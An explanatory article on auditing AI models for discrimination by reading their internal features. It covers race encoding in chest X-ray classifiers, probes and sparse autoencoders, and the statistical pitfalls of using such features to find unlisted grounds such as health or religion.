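# Finding Unlisted Grounds of Discrimination by Reading an AI Model's Internal Features

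## What a model can know about a person, and what an audit normally checks

A fairness audit tests whether a decision system treats some groups of people worse than others. Companies, regulators and researchers audit software that scores loan applications, ranks job candidates or reads medical scans. The auditor usually checks a short list of attributes, most often race and sex, because the law names them or the dataset records them. But people also differ in health, religion, family status, region and language, and a model can pick up traces of these even from data that doesn't record them.

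Many of these systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an answer through long chains of intermediate numbers. Researchers have learned to interpret some of these numbers, including some that track personal attributes. An audit could therefore reverse the usual order by first finding which attributes a model tracks and then deciding which ones to test. Whether this works depends on what we can conclude from finding an attribute inside a model. Chest X-rays are a good example because researchers have been arguing about this question in that field since 2022.

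### How an ordinary audit works

The auditor picks an attribute and then either compares groups or builds matched pairs. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, ran a large group comparison on 133 models that detect disease in medical images. For each model they computed a performance figure $m_j$ for every group $j$ and took the distance between the highest group and the lowest:

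$$\hat{\Delta} = \max_j m_j - \min_j m_j$$

One such figure is the false positive rate, the share of images without a disease that the model flags anyway. Their model for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) had a false positive rate of 34% for Asian patients and 11% for Hispanic or Latino patients, a gap of 23 points. Because each group has a limited number of images, chance alone would have produced a gap of about 3 points.

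A matched pair is two inputs that are the same except for the attribute under test. With a job application, the auditor can swap the applicant's name. An X-ray has no name to swap, so Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, trained an image generator to redraw a patient's X-ray as it might look if the patient's race or sex were different, then checked whether a diagnostic model's output changed. On two public collections of chest X-rays, the method flagged bias about 96 percent of the time for strongly biased models and about 15 percent of the time for the least biased ones. If the redrawn image also differs in something medical, the auditor will wrongly attribute the effect of that difference to race or sex.

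Both procedures require the auditor to choose the attribute in advance. The index $j$ in the formula above requires a record of which group each person belongs to. In a matched pair, everything the auditor did not vary is the same in both halves, so its effect cancels out. Suppose a lender's model wrongly turns down 10 percent of creditworthy men and 10 percent of creditworthy women. Suppose also that one in five of these creditworthy applicants has a chronic illness, equally among men and women, and that every wrongful refusal falls on someone in that group. The model then turns down half of the creditworthy applicants who are ill and none of the others, but an audit by sex would find no gap.

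The chest X-ray data have the same limit. Only two of the six collections that Lotfinia and colleagues used record patients' race and insurance, so nobody could use the other four to compare false positive rates between insurance groups. Where the comparison was possible, the rates differed significantly in all 117 chest X-ray models.

An audit can mistake the effect of an unlisted attribute for the effect of a listed one. The pneumothorax figures above pool several hospitals. Every Hispanic or Latino test patient came from one hospital in Boston, and most Asian patients came from Stanford. Across the 117 models, the median race gap in false positives was 21 points on the pooled data, 12 points within the Boston hospital and 6 within Stanford. A good part of the pooled race gap was apparently due to differences between hospitals.

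### Reading a model from the inside

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, called its activations, and each position in that list is a neuron. In DenseNet-121, an image network common in chest X-ray research, the last list before the output has 1,024 entries. Researchers still disagree about how often a single neuron represents a single recognisable concept.

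The simplest reading tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts an attribute from the activations $x$ of a frozen network:

$$p(\text{attribute} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The researcher collects activations for people whose attribute is on record and fits the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. For example, if a layer has only two neurons, with fitted weights $(2, -1)$ and offset $-0.5$, then the sum for a patient whose activations are $(1, 0.5)$ is $2 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 1$, and the probe gives a probability of 0.73. The usual score for a probe is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen person who has the attribute above a randomly chosen person who does not. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

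A probe needs labelled people, so it has the same blind spot as the audit: nobody fits a probe for an attribute that nobody thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

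ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of $W_d$ are the dictionary items, which researchers call features, and $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active. The first term of the loss $L$ penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes using many features at once. Designers usually fix the length of the dictionary items so that the network cannot lower the second penalty by rescaling instead of using fewer features.

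Suppose the activation is $(3, 4)$ and the dictionary holds the three items $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The first two together reproduce the activation exactly with strengths 3 and 4, which at $\lambda = 0.1$ gives a penalty of 0.7. The third reproduces it alone with strength 5, which gives a penalty of 0.5, so training favours the third. If that item fires mainly on text about pregnancy, a person or, more usually, another language model labels it "pregnancy". The label is added only after training, which is why some researchers hope that SAEs will turn up attributes missing from every list.

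Probes and SAEs only read activations, so to test whether the network uses a direction $v$, researchers change the activations and observe the output. Steering replaces an activation $x$ with $x + \alpha v$. Ablation removes the direction by replacing $x$ with $x - (v \cdot x)\,v$, where $v$ has length 1. For an SAE feature, ablation sets $f_i$ to zero. Steering with a large $\alpha$ can push the network into states that no real input produces, so a strong response shows only that the direction can affect the output. Ablation on ordinary inputs gives better evidence of whether the network normally uses the direction.

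### Represented, used, disparity

Three claims about an attribute each need their own evidence. The attribute is *represented* in a model if someone can read it from the activations. It is *used* if it changes the decision. There is a *disparity* if groups fare differently as a result.

Finding that a model represents a patient's race does not show that the model uses it, as a two-neuron example illustrates. Suppose the disease score is $x_1 + x_2$, and a probe finds that $x_1 - x_2$ reveals the patient's race. Both quantities depend on both neurons. If a researcher ablates the race direction, activations of $(3, 1)$ become $(2, 2)$, but the disease score stays at 4. The race information has no effect on the diagnosis, even though the same neurons carry both.

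Unequal outcomes do not show that a model uses an attribute either. A model can make more errors on a group because the disease is rarer in that group, or because the group's scans come from a different machine. A model can also use an attribute without treating anyone unfairly, as when age is relevant to a diagnosis.

### Race in chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that standard classifiers labelled ill patients healthy more often when the patients belonged to under-served groups. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, offered a possible mechanism for this disparity. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from the image alone, which most radiologists had assumed was nearly impossible. The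 networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals they had not trained on, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT, and 0.81 on mammograms.

They then looked for an ordinary explanation and tested the candidates one at a time:

- Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55.
- The disease labels managed at most 0.61, and among patients with no disease at all the image networks still scored above 0.9.
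- Breast density with age added gave 0.61 on mammograms, against 0.81 for the image.
- Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65.
- With the brightest pixels clipped, so as to hide bone density, the networks still scored about 0.95.

The signal was not confined to one part of the image either, since a ninth of the image was usually enough for nearly full accuracy. The networks still worked on images filtered to leave only fine texture, which radiologists on the team could no longer recognise as X-rays. The team could not identify what the networks were detecting.

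Later work has partly explained how models predict race from X-rays. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, summarise findings that an X-ray's grey-level histogram is enough to predict race, and that recording conditions such as the direction of the beam contribute a lot. The X-ray result does not apply to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reported that networks predicted race poorly from heart ultrasound, apparently by relying on known confounders. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), a probe on a general-purpose X-ray model again outperformed human readers, in this case three experienced radiologists who assessed the same 480 images.

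The figures of 0.91 to 0.99 come from networks trained to detect race, so they measure how much information about race is in the *image*. The figures are lower for the information retained by networks trained only to detect disease. Sutariya and Petersen built a disease classifier with several precautions against bias, such as using only frontal views. They then froze it, fitted a race classifier on top and got 0.64. Cropping the images to the lungs left the figure at 0.64 at the original hospital and lowered it from 0.62 to 0.59 at a second one, with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy.

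### Do the disease classifiers use it?

Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can detect race, but noted that their study established no new disparity. In the same paragraph, they wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes by race. They inferred this link by combining their result with the earlier finding that outcomes differ.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tested that link. Part of the evidence for it was that a new output layer on top of a frozen disease classifier could predict race. They repeated this test and added other networks for comparison. The race AUCs were 0.78 to 0.80 on the disease classifier, depending on the group, 0.77 to 0.79 on a network trained only on everyday photographs (ImageNet), and 0.67 to 0.75 on an untrained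 network with random weights. A good probe score therefore does not show that training on disease taught the network anything about race, and it tells an auditor very little without a baseline of this kind.

They also checked whether the disparity remained in a fairer comparison. Black patients in these datasets are younger and have different rates of disease, so the researchers drew new test sets that balanced race, age and prevalence. On the CheXpert data from Stanford, the false positive rate for the label "no finding" was 23 percent for Black patients and 20 percent for White patients. After resampling, it was about 20 percent for every group. A gap remained for pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, which the model detected in 72 percent of cases in Black patients and 78 percent in White patients. The researchers then inspected the main directions of variation in the activations.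 Race did not visibly line up with disease, although age did, with younger patients clustering near "no finding". Some statistical tests picked up weak associations between race and the disease scores. The researchers concluded that they had no strong evidence that the model used race to predict disease, but could not rule it out. In a second paper, *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) ran similar tests on a foundation model, a large network trained for general use, and found more pronounced differences between racial groups.

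In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on the Boston data with varying tasks, algorithms and settings, and reached the opposite conclusion, that the models take demographic shortcuts. For each model, they measured how well a probe could read an attribute and how unequal the error rates were. The two were positively correlated, at 0.82 for age with "no finding", 0.71 for race with effusion and 0.59 for sex with pneumothorax.

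A correlation across models is weaker than that, because some training settings might raise both quantities without either one causing the other. An earlier paper, *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), tries to get closer to a cause by deliberately varying the encoding and checking whether the unfairness changes with it. Yang and colleagues also have some evidence of this kind. Training methods that remove group information from the activations closed the gaps at the original hospital with little loss of accuracy. At new hospitals, models with less demographic encoding also tended to stay fairer than models chosen for their small gap at the original hospital. The disagreement with Glocker's group is also smaller than the two conclusions suggest. Yang's group found some of its strongest correlations for age, where Glocker's group had also seen a pattern,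 and Yang's race result concerns effusion, the one condition where the earlier disparity had survived resampling.

### What has been found since

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) is the most direct test so far, because it measured all three quantities on the same models and the same Boston patients. The researchers fitted a probe for each of 24 attributes. They then subtracted from the activations everything that a linear formula could predict from the attribute, retrained the disease classifier on what was left and recorded the drop in AUC.

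| Attribute | Represented (probe AUC) | Used (loss of disease AUC after removal) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to read but made practically no difference to the diagnosis. Of the attributes on the list, heart failure affected the diagnosis most, though it was harder to read than sex.

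The third quantity, the gap in disease AUC between the best-served and worst-served racial groups, did not follow the same pattern as the other two. It averaged 0.069, and removing race from the activations barely changed it, from 0.071 to 0.070 on the six models tested that way. However, the removal was linear, and a more flexible probe could still recover race from the cleaned activations with an AUC of 0.91, so a nonlinear classifier could in principle still use race. A harsher, nonlinear removal on five attributes left sex and race at the bottom of the ranking, which makes such use less likely in these models.

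The 0.069 may be partly noise, because a gap between the best and worst of four groups can never be negative and so chance alone pushes it above zero. On images from the same hospital, Lotfinia and colleagues found a median race gap in AUC of 0.060, where chance would give 0.046, and the gap was not significant in any of their 117 models. However, 107 of the 117 models showed a significant race gap in false positives at that hospital. Both results can hold because the models sort ill from healthy about equally well within each group, but one group's scores run higher overall, so a single cut-off for everyone flags more of its healthy members. The same pattern appeared with encoders trained on race-balanced data and with an untrained encoder. This suggests that a developer should look at the cut-off before trying to remove race information from the model, though the comparison does not show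 why the scores differ.

There is better evidence that models use age. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, ablated the age and sex directions in six models of retinal photographs and chest X-rays, and disease accuracy fell in all twelve combinations of model and task. The classifier may be using age as a shortcut because the ill patients in the data are older, or the disease may look like ageing, in which case ablation destroys real medical signal. To test this, Sharma paired each ill patient with a healthy one of similar age, and of the same sex where numbers allowed, and repeated the ablation. An age shortcut can't help distinguish the patients in such pairs, so removing it should not lower accuracy, but removing real medical signal still would. The loss vanished, to within 0.005 AUC, which suggests a shortcut. The original losses on chest X-rays were small, between 0.013 and 0.026,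 and Sharma did not test race.

*SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) collects thirteen methods for detecting shortcuts, three of which falsely detected a shortcut every time on data that contained none. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) studied privacy instead of diagnosis. Probes read age, race and sex from all three of its models, but how strongly a model encoded a patient's demographics did not predict how vulnerable that patient was to a privacy leak.

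Nearly all of this concerns frozen models with a simple classifier on top, while hospitals commonly use models trained further on local data. Sharma further trained one retinal model on a small dataset. Its accuracy stayed the same, but the link between its glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes nearly doubled.

The ranking in Kim and colleagues gives mixed support to choosing test attributes by looking inside a model. Four of the five attributes that mattered most were health conditions (heart failure, atrial fibrillation, acute kidney injury and anaemia), which are not on the usual list of race, sex and age. A chest X-ray model that responds to signs of heart failure is probably using medically relevant information, so use of an attribute does not by itself show discrimination. Encoding strength, however, was a poor guide to the ranking. The odds ratio, which measures how much more often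 a disease occurs in people with the attribute, was a much better guide, and anyone can compute it from patient records without examining the model's internals. It accounted for about half of the variation in use, and encoding strength added less than one percentage point.

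## Listing a model's features first and choosing what to test afterwards

Kim and colleagues could rank 24 attributes by their effect on a diagnosis because the patients' records covered all of them. A company that runs application letters through a language model rarely has such records. A letter may mention a pregnancy, a mosque or a year of illness, but if no database column records these details, nobody can compute an odds ratio or fit a probe for them. An SAE doesn't need such records, so its dictionary of features could supply a list of attributes to test.

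An audit that starts from the dictionary has five steps:

1. Run a large sample of the system's own inputs through the model and record how strongly each SAE feature fires on each input. Language models split text into short pieces called tokens, and a feature has a separate value at every token, so the auditor usually keeps the highest value in the text.
2. Give a second language model some texts on which a feature fires strongly and some on which it fires weakly or not at all, and have it write a label for the difference.
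3. Keep the features that predict the decision, and also those whose labels describe a person, whether or not they predict anything.
4. Turn each one into a hypothesis about the input, for example that a letter mentioning parental leave gets a lower score.
5. Write matched pairs that differ only in that respect and compare the decisions.

Before testing matched pairs, the auditor knows at most that the model represents an attribute and that the attribute is correlated with the decision. The pairs test whether the model uses the attribute to decide. Even if it does, men and women may not be affected differently, because the model may penalize a phrase that both write equally often.

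### Enumerating biases without a list of groups

The idea is older than the current work on SAEs. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) wanted to find biases without naming any groups in advance. They give caste as an example of what a fixed list can miss. An expert in the United States may never think to test for it, and would then miss a bias against certain Indian surnames.

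A word embedding gives every word one fixed vector, and words that occur in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. Swinger and colleagues took first names from US Social Security records and dropped those, such as May and Virginia, that usually mean something else in running text. A clustering algorithm then sorted the remaining names into 12 groups using only their vectors. The same algorithm sorted 30,000 common lower-case words into 64 categories, such as food or occupations. For each name group $i$ and category $j$, the method picks the three words $w$ with the highest score

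$$(\bar{X}_i - \mu) \cdot (\bar{w} - \bar{A}_j)$$

Here $\bar{X}_i$ is the average vector of the names in the group, $\mu$ is the average over all groups, $\bar{w}$ is the word's vector scaled to length 1, and $\bar{A}_j$ is the average vector for the word's category. A word scores high if it is more strongly associated with this group of names than other words in its category are.

With 12 groups and 64 categories there are up to 768 associations, and picking the best three words from a category will produce apparent associations even in random data. To measure this effect, the researchers randomly rotated all the word vectors, kept the names fixed, and repeated the selection, 10,000 times in all. A rotation preserves the distances between words but destroys any alignment with the names. The p-value of an association is the share of rotations that scored at least as high as the real data.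 The researchers then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets the cut-off so that no more than 5 percent of the reported associations should be false on average.

The method reported 235 associations in an embedding trained on Google News, and 160 and 442 in two embeddings trained on web text. US crowd workers then matched words from the top tests to the groups of names according to society's stereotypes, choosing among eight groups on average. Their most common choice agreed with the algorithm 72, 80 and 48 percent of the time for the three embeddings respectively. The groups differed by sex, race and age, although the algorithm had no data on these. One group consisted of evidently Israeli names. Another was associated with words such as "mosques", "hijab" and "cricketer", which points to religion and region, even though the researchers had no data on religion. *Wide range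 screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (Rozado, 2019) screened embeddings with large lists of positive and negative words and reported negative associations with working-class status, old age, plain looks and Islam, among others. Rozado also doubted that the single word "bias" should cover such a mixed collection of associations, whose causes are often unclear.

Swinger and colleagues' method still depends partly on the auditor's choices, because somebody has to supply the names. First names never produced a substantial Asian-American cluster, even when the researchers asked for many clusters, but surnames did. The researchers warn that the method can miss small minorities and any group whose names do not stand out.

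An embedding also makes no decisions, so all of these findings are about how it represents words. The researchers sketched how an association could affect a decision. In the Google News embedding, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback" (a position in American football), while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". A job application with the name removed could still carry information about the applicant's sex or race through their college sport. Of 2,713 such combinations of significant associations, 99 percent followed this pattern.

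### Known and unknown concepts

By 2025, SAEs had done badly in several large comparisons with simpler tools, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced that it would give them lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these comparisons tested SAEs on the wrong task. In each one, the researcher names a concept before using the tool to detect it or to steer a model towards it. Peng and colleagues expect SAEs to be worse at detection than probes on the model's activations, because SAE features come from an imperfect reconstruction of those activations and so carry less information. For steering, prompting the model works well because developers train language models to follow instructions.

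On this view, the SAE's advantage is that it can list candidates when nobody can name the concept in advance. "Unknown" here means only that the auditor doesn't know the concept is affecting the scores, even if it is as familiar as parental leave.

Most of the direct evidence for this comes from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the same five people. Their method takes texts with a known outcome and looks for concepts that predict it. They use a commercial embedding model to turn each text into a vector of 1,536 numbers, then train a small SAE with about a thousand features on the vectors. A regression that sets most coefficients to zero selects 20 features that predict the outcome. For each of these, a language model compares ten texts on which the feature fires strongly with ten on which it fires weakly, and proposes a label.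 The researchers repeat this step three times and keep the label that best predicts the feature's behaviour on 200 further texts.

The auditor will act on the label, so it matters how much can go wrong between the feature and its label. Let $Z$ be 1 when the feature fires on a text and 0 otherwise, let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the text contains the labelled concept, and let $Y$ be the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The separation score is the difference in average outcome,

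$$S(Z) = \left| E[Y \mid Z = 1] - E[Y \mid Z = 0] \right|$$

and Movva and colleagues prove that

$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min\{\text{recall}, \text{precision}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat{Z} = 0],\ \Pr[Z = 0]\}}$$

Here precision is the share of texts containing the concept that make the feature fire, and recall is the share of texts making the feature fire that contain the concept. Suppose a lender's approval rate is 30 points lower for letters that make some feature fire, and that 95 percent of letters have neither the feature nor the concept. If precision and recall are both 0.9, then $\delta$ is about 0.11, and the approval gap for letters containing the labelled concept must be at least 19 points. If both are 0.7, then $\delta$ is 0.32, no gap is guaranteed, and the labelled concept might have nothing to do with approvals.

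The researchers tried the method on news headline clicks, star ratings in restaurant reviews, and the party of speakers in the US Congress. They generated 20 hypotheses for each and checked them on texts they had set aside. A language model marked which of these texts contained each concept, so the check did not involve the SAE. Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 were significant at a threshold of 0.0025, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three competing methods. For instance, headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and headlines with a question for the reader got fewer.

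Part of this success comes from the rest of the pipeline. When the researchers removed the SAE and kept everything else, the best variant still found 30 significant hypotheses, but its labels were less accurate. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.64, compared with 0.84 with the SAE. On the speeches, the whole procedure with the SAE took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while the two competitors that have a language model read every text cost $11 and $70 on a smaller sample.

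None of these outcomes is a decision about a person. Peng and colleagues propose using SAEs to study fairness, and one of the research problems they list is to find which features high-stakes decision tools based on language models rely on. They point out that existing studies of hiring test particular demographic attributes and that SAEs could widen the range of attributes tested, but they do not carry out such an audit.

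Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, come somewhat closer. They pass texts through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and use an existing SAE with 65,536 features to mark which concepts each text contains. They then look for pairs of features that occur together far more often than expected by chance but whose labels have little in common. In 5,000 internet comments, features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion. When the researchers mixed ten texts containing artificial correlations (Croatian text full of emojis, for example) into 990 ordinary ones, the SAE method recovered the correlations. A language model that read the texts directly found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. However, the finding on offensive comments describes a dataset, not a model's decisions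 to accept or reject people.

Movva's and Jiang's methods both apply an SAE to a separate model that only reads the texts. An auditor could do the same without access to the decision system's internals, which makes the approach much more practical. But the features then come from the reading model, and the system under audit may represent something else. Only that system's decisions, used first in the regression and then in the matched pairs, connect the features to it.

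### False alarms in a large dictionary

SAEs for language models are usually much larger than Movva's, and 16,384 features is a common size. Even if none of these features is related to the decision, testing each one at the 5 percent level will flag about 819 of them. Some of those will have labels about health, family or religion, so an auditor could assemble a plausible list of discriminatory grounds from chance results alone.

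The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. For 16,384 features, the threshold falls to about 0.000003, and the chance of even one false alarm in the whole dictionary is then at most 5 percent. The cost is that real effects become harder to detect. For a matched-pair test, the number of pairs needed to detect a real effect with 80 percent probability (the test's power) is approximately

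$$n = \left( \frac{z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{0.8}}{d} \right)^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the threshold, $d$ is the average difference within a pair divided by its standard deviation, and $z_q$ is the point below which a share $q$ of the normal distribution lies. At the 5 percent level the numerator is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. At the Bonferroni threshold it is 4.67 + 0.84 = 5.51. The ratio of the squares is 3.9, so the corrected test needs roughly four times as many pairs. For a small effect of $d = 0.1$, the numbers are:

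| Features or hypotheses tested | False alarms expected at 5% | Bonferroni threshold | Pairs needed for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 785 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.0025 | 1,494 |
| 16,384 | 819 | 0.000003 | 3,035 |
| 131,072 | 6,554 | 0.0000004 | 3,504 |

An auditor who applies the strict threshold but still uses 785 pairs will detect the effect only about 3 percent of the time. But making the dictionary eight times as large increases the number of pairs needed per feature by only about 15 percent.

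The main obstacle is the total number of pairs, because every feature needs its own. Testing all 16,384 features would take nearly 50 million pairs, while choosing 20 hypotheses first and testing only those takes about 30,000. This is why the procedure filters before it tests, and why Movva and colleagues could use a threshold of 0.0025. Filtering first is valid only if the final test uses fresh data. An auditor who picks the 20 strongest features and then tests them on the same letters has in effect tested all 16,384, so the stricter threshold for that many tests still applies.

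However, filtering features by their association with the decision works poorly for rare attributes. Suppose a feature fires on one letter in a thousand, and the lender approves half of all letters but only about a quarter of these. The auditor would need roughly 120,000 letters to detect the difference at the strict threshold. Matched pairs avoid this problem because the auditor can write the attribute into as many letters as the test requires. This is a good reason to keep features that describe a person even if they show no association with the decision.

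A stricter threshold also doesn't protect against confounding. If letters that mention Polish tend to come from applicants with short credit histories, a language feature will predict refusals with a very small p-value, and more data will make it smaller still. The matched pair avoids this problem by holding credit history constant.

### Do SAEs find anything that simpler tools miss?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran one of the comparisons that Peng and colleagues set aside. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, and trained some probes on the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B and others on its SAE features. The SAE probes were best on 2.2 percent of the tasks. They also had no consistent advantage when the training data was scarce, imbalanced or partly mislabelled. All of these tasks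 start from a known concept, so the distinction between known and unknown concepts does account for this part of the paper.

It applies less well to another part of the work, in which Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find flaws in datasets. One dataset contained texts by humans and by ChatGPT. A feature that separated the two well fired mainly on full stops, which revealed that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in one. An auditor hopes to find unexpected cues of this kind. But when the researchers ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looked at where it responded most strongly, it also responded to punctuation. In a second dataset, an SAE feature revealed sentences that were wrongly marked as grammatical, and an ordinary probe found these too.

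An auditor can copy this simpler method, because the system's decisions provide the labels. The auditor fits a probe that predicts refusal, runs it over a large body of text and reads the passages that activate it most strongly. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that SAEs have one theoretical advantage here. An ordinary probe gives a single direction, and its strongest responses show the most important pattern, whereas an SAE splits the signal into many features. This matters a good deal for an audit, because the strongest predictor of a refused loan is presumably something legitimate, like low income, and an unlisted ground may rank tenth or fiftieth. Movva found 45 significant hypotheses with the SAE and 30 without it, which suggests that the advantage is real but not overwhelming.

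Even a well-labelled feature may not reveal anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights. They had a language model label a sample of the features and scored each label by whether it helped to identify the words on which the feature fired. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The random networks' features tended to fire on one word or a few, while features from the later layers of trained models covered a wider range of words.

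A network with random weights still preserves information about which words are in its input, and an SAE can recover it. So a feature labelled "pregnancy" may show only that the word "pregnant" occurs in the letters, which the auditor could have learned from a word count. Glocker's group found a similar problem with X-rays, where a probe could predict race fairly well from an untrained network. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomized models. Such features do little harm to the discovery procedure, since the word may still affect the decision, but they are weak evidence that the model represents the attribute beyond registering the word.

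Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the SAE instead of the model. They fixed parts of it at random values, or let its dictionary directions move only a short distance from a random start. The resulting features were nearly as easy to label as those of a fully trained SAE (0.87 against 0.90) and about as good for editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). A high average label score is therefore not enough to show that a dictionary has found the model's own concepts.

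### Features that fail to fire

One fault in individual features is that a general feature often splits into narrower ones as SAEs get larger, so that "math" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a more troublesome variant in *A is for Absorption*. They found a feature that looks like a good detector for words beginning with S but does not fire on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" fires instead and also carries the information about its first letter.

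The sparsity penalty causes a general feature to stay off for some texts that contain its concept. Suppose a general concept has the direction $(1, 0)$, a specific one has the direction $(0, 1)$, and the specific concept never occurs without the general one. A text with both has the activation $(1, 1)$. Two separate dictionary items reproduce it with strengths 1 and 1, a total of 2, while a single item pointing along $(0.71, 0.71)$ reproduces it with a strength of 1.41. The single item has a lower penalty, so training folds the general concept into the specific item and switches the general feature off for those texts. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. They found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and they warn in particular against relying on single features to track bias.

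An invented example shows how this could mislead an auditor. Out of 1,000 letters, 250 mention religion, and 50 of those mention a mosque. The model refuses 60 percent of the letters that mention a mosque and 20 percent of all the others. If the religion feature fired on all 250 letters, the refusal rate would be 28 percent where it fires and 20 percent where it doesn't. But if a mosque feature has absorbed those 50 letters, the religion feature fires on only 200, and the refusal rate is 20 percent for those and 22.5 percent for the rest. Mentioning religion then appears to make refusal slightly less likely. The dictionary still contains evidence of the effect, because the refusal rate is 60 percent where the mosque feature fires and 20 percent elsewhere. An auditor who only searches the labels for "religion" will miss this, but can find it by going through the whole inventory.

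Labels can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors" identifies Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989. Labels have also misled researchers working on clinical text. Another feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, where it did not fire on the phrase. If applicants write in several languages, an inventory built from English features could miss the same attribute in letters written in other languages.

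### Checking without the SAE, and what the check cannot reach

Peng and colleagues reply to most of these objections that once the SAE has been used to find a concept, the researcher can label the texts for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the activations. A feature that fires unreliably, or a dictionary no better than a random one, may lead to a bad hypothesis, but the test will then reject it, as it would a bad hypothesis from any other source. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which uses a language model to write the hypotheses, likewise treats a detected concept as a candidate for audit, not as a finding of discrimination.

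Wrong labels can cause both false alarms and omissions, and the reply works better against false alarms. An auditor who trusts the label on the Italian feature will write pairs that vary the names of scientists, see no effect and move on, missing a real penalty for Italian applicants. Reading the texts on which the feature fires most strongly before writing any pairs would catch this mistake.

The later test will miss any attribute that has no feature in the dictionary. To measure how many features a dictionary can miss, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Some appeared in one example in 16, others in fewer than one in 300,000. They trained four types of SAE with the correct dictionary size. All four reconstructed the activations reasonably well, accounting for 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features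 and the best recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. In one test on mortgage lending, researchers looked for race features and found none, even though the model carried a racial signal.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about larger dictionaries. They argue that as an SAE grows, it recovers more of a fixed set of basic features, starting with the most common. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two embedding models, and about 70 percent of the features in dictionaries of around 4,000 had a match in every larger one. General features that had disappeared through splitting sometimes came back at the largest sizes, and in a geography test the SAEs recovered every level of the hierarchy best at 65,000 features or more. If this holds for other models, splitting is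 partly a problem of medium-sized dictionaries. But the theory also implies that SAEs recover rare attributes last, which agrees with the artificial test.

Whether a concept is rare depends on the texts. A long illness may seldom come up on the web but appear in one of every ten letters to an insurer, so training the SAE on those letters should bring it into the dictionary sooner. Movva's small dictionaries follow this logic. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialized SAEs for rare concepts in a chosen domain, which helps once someone has chosen the domain. But a small religious minority among the applicants remains rare even in the applicants' own letters, and Swinger and colleagues had the same trouble with small groups in 2018. Finding no feature for such a group in the inventory is therefore poor evidence that the model treats the group fairly.

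A feature can also exist in the SAE but be missing from the list an auditor receives. The SAE used by Jiang and colleagues has 65,536 features, but they found published labels for only 61,521. They suggest the other labels may be missing because Goodfire, the company that released the SAE, had removed many harmful features. The missing 4,015 could well include slurs and hostile stereotypes, which a fairness auditor would want to see first.

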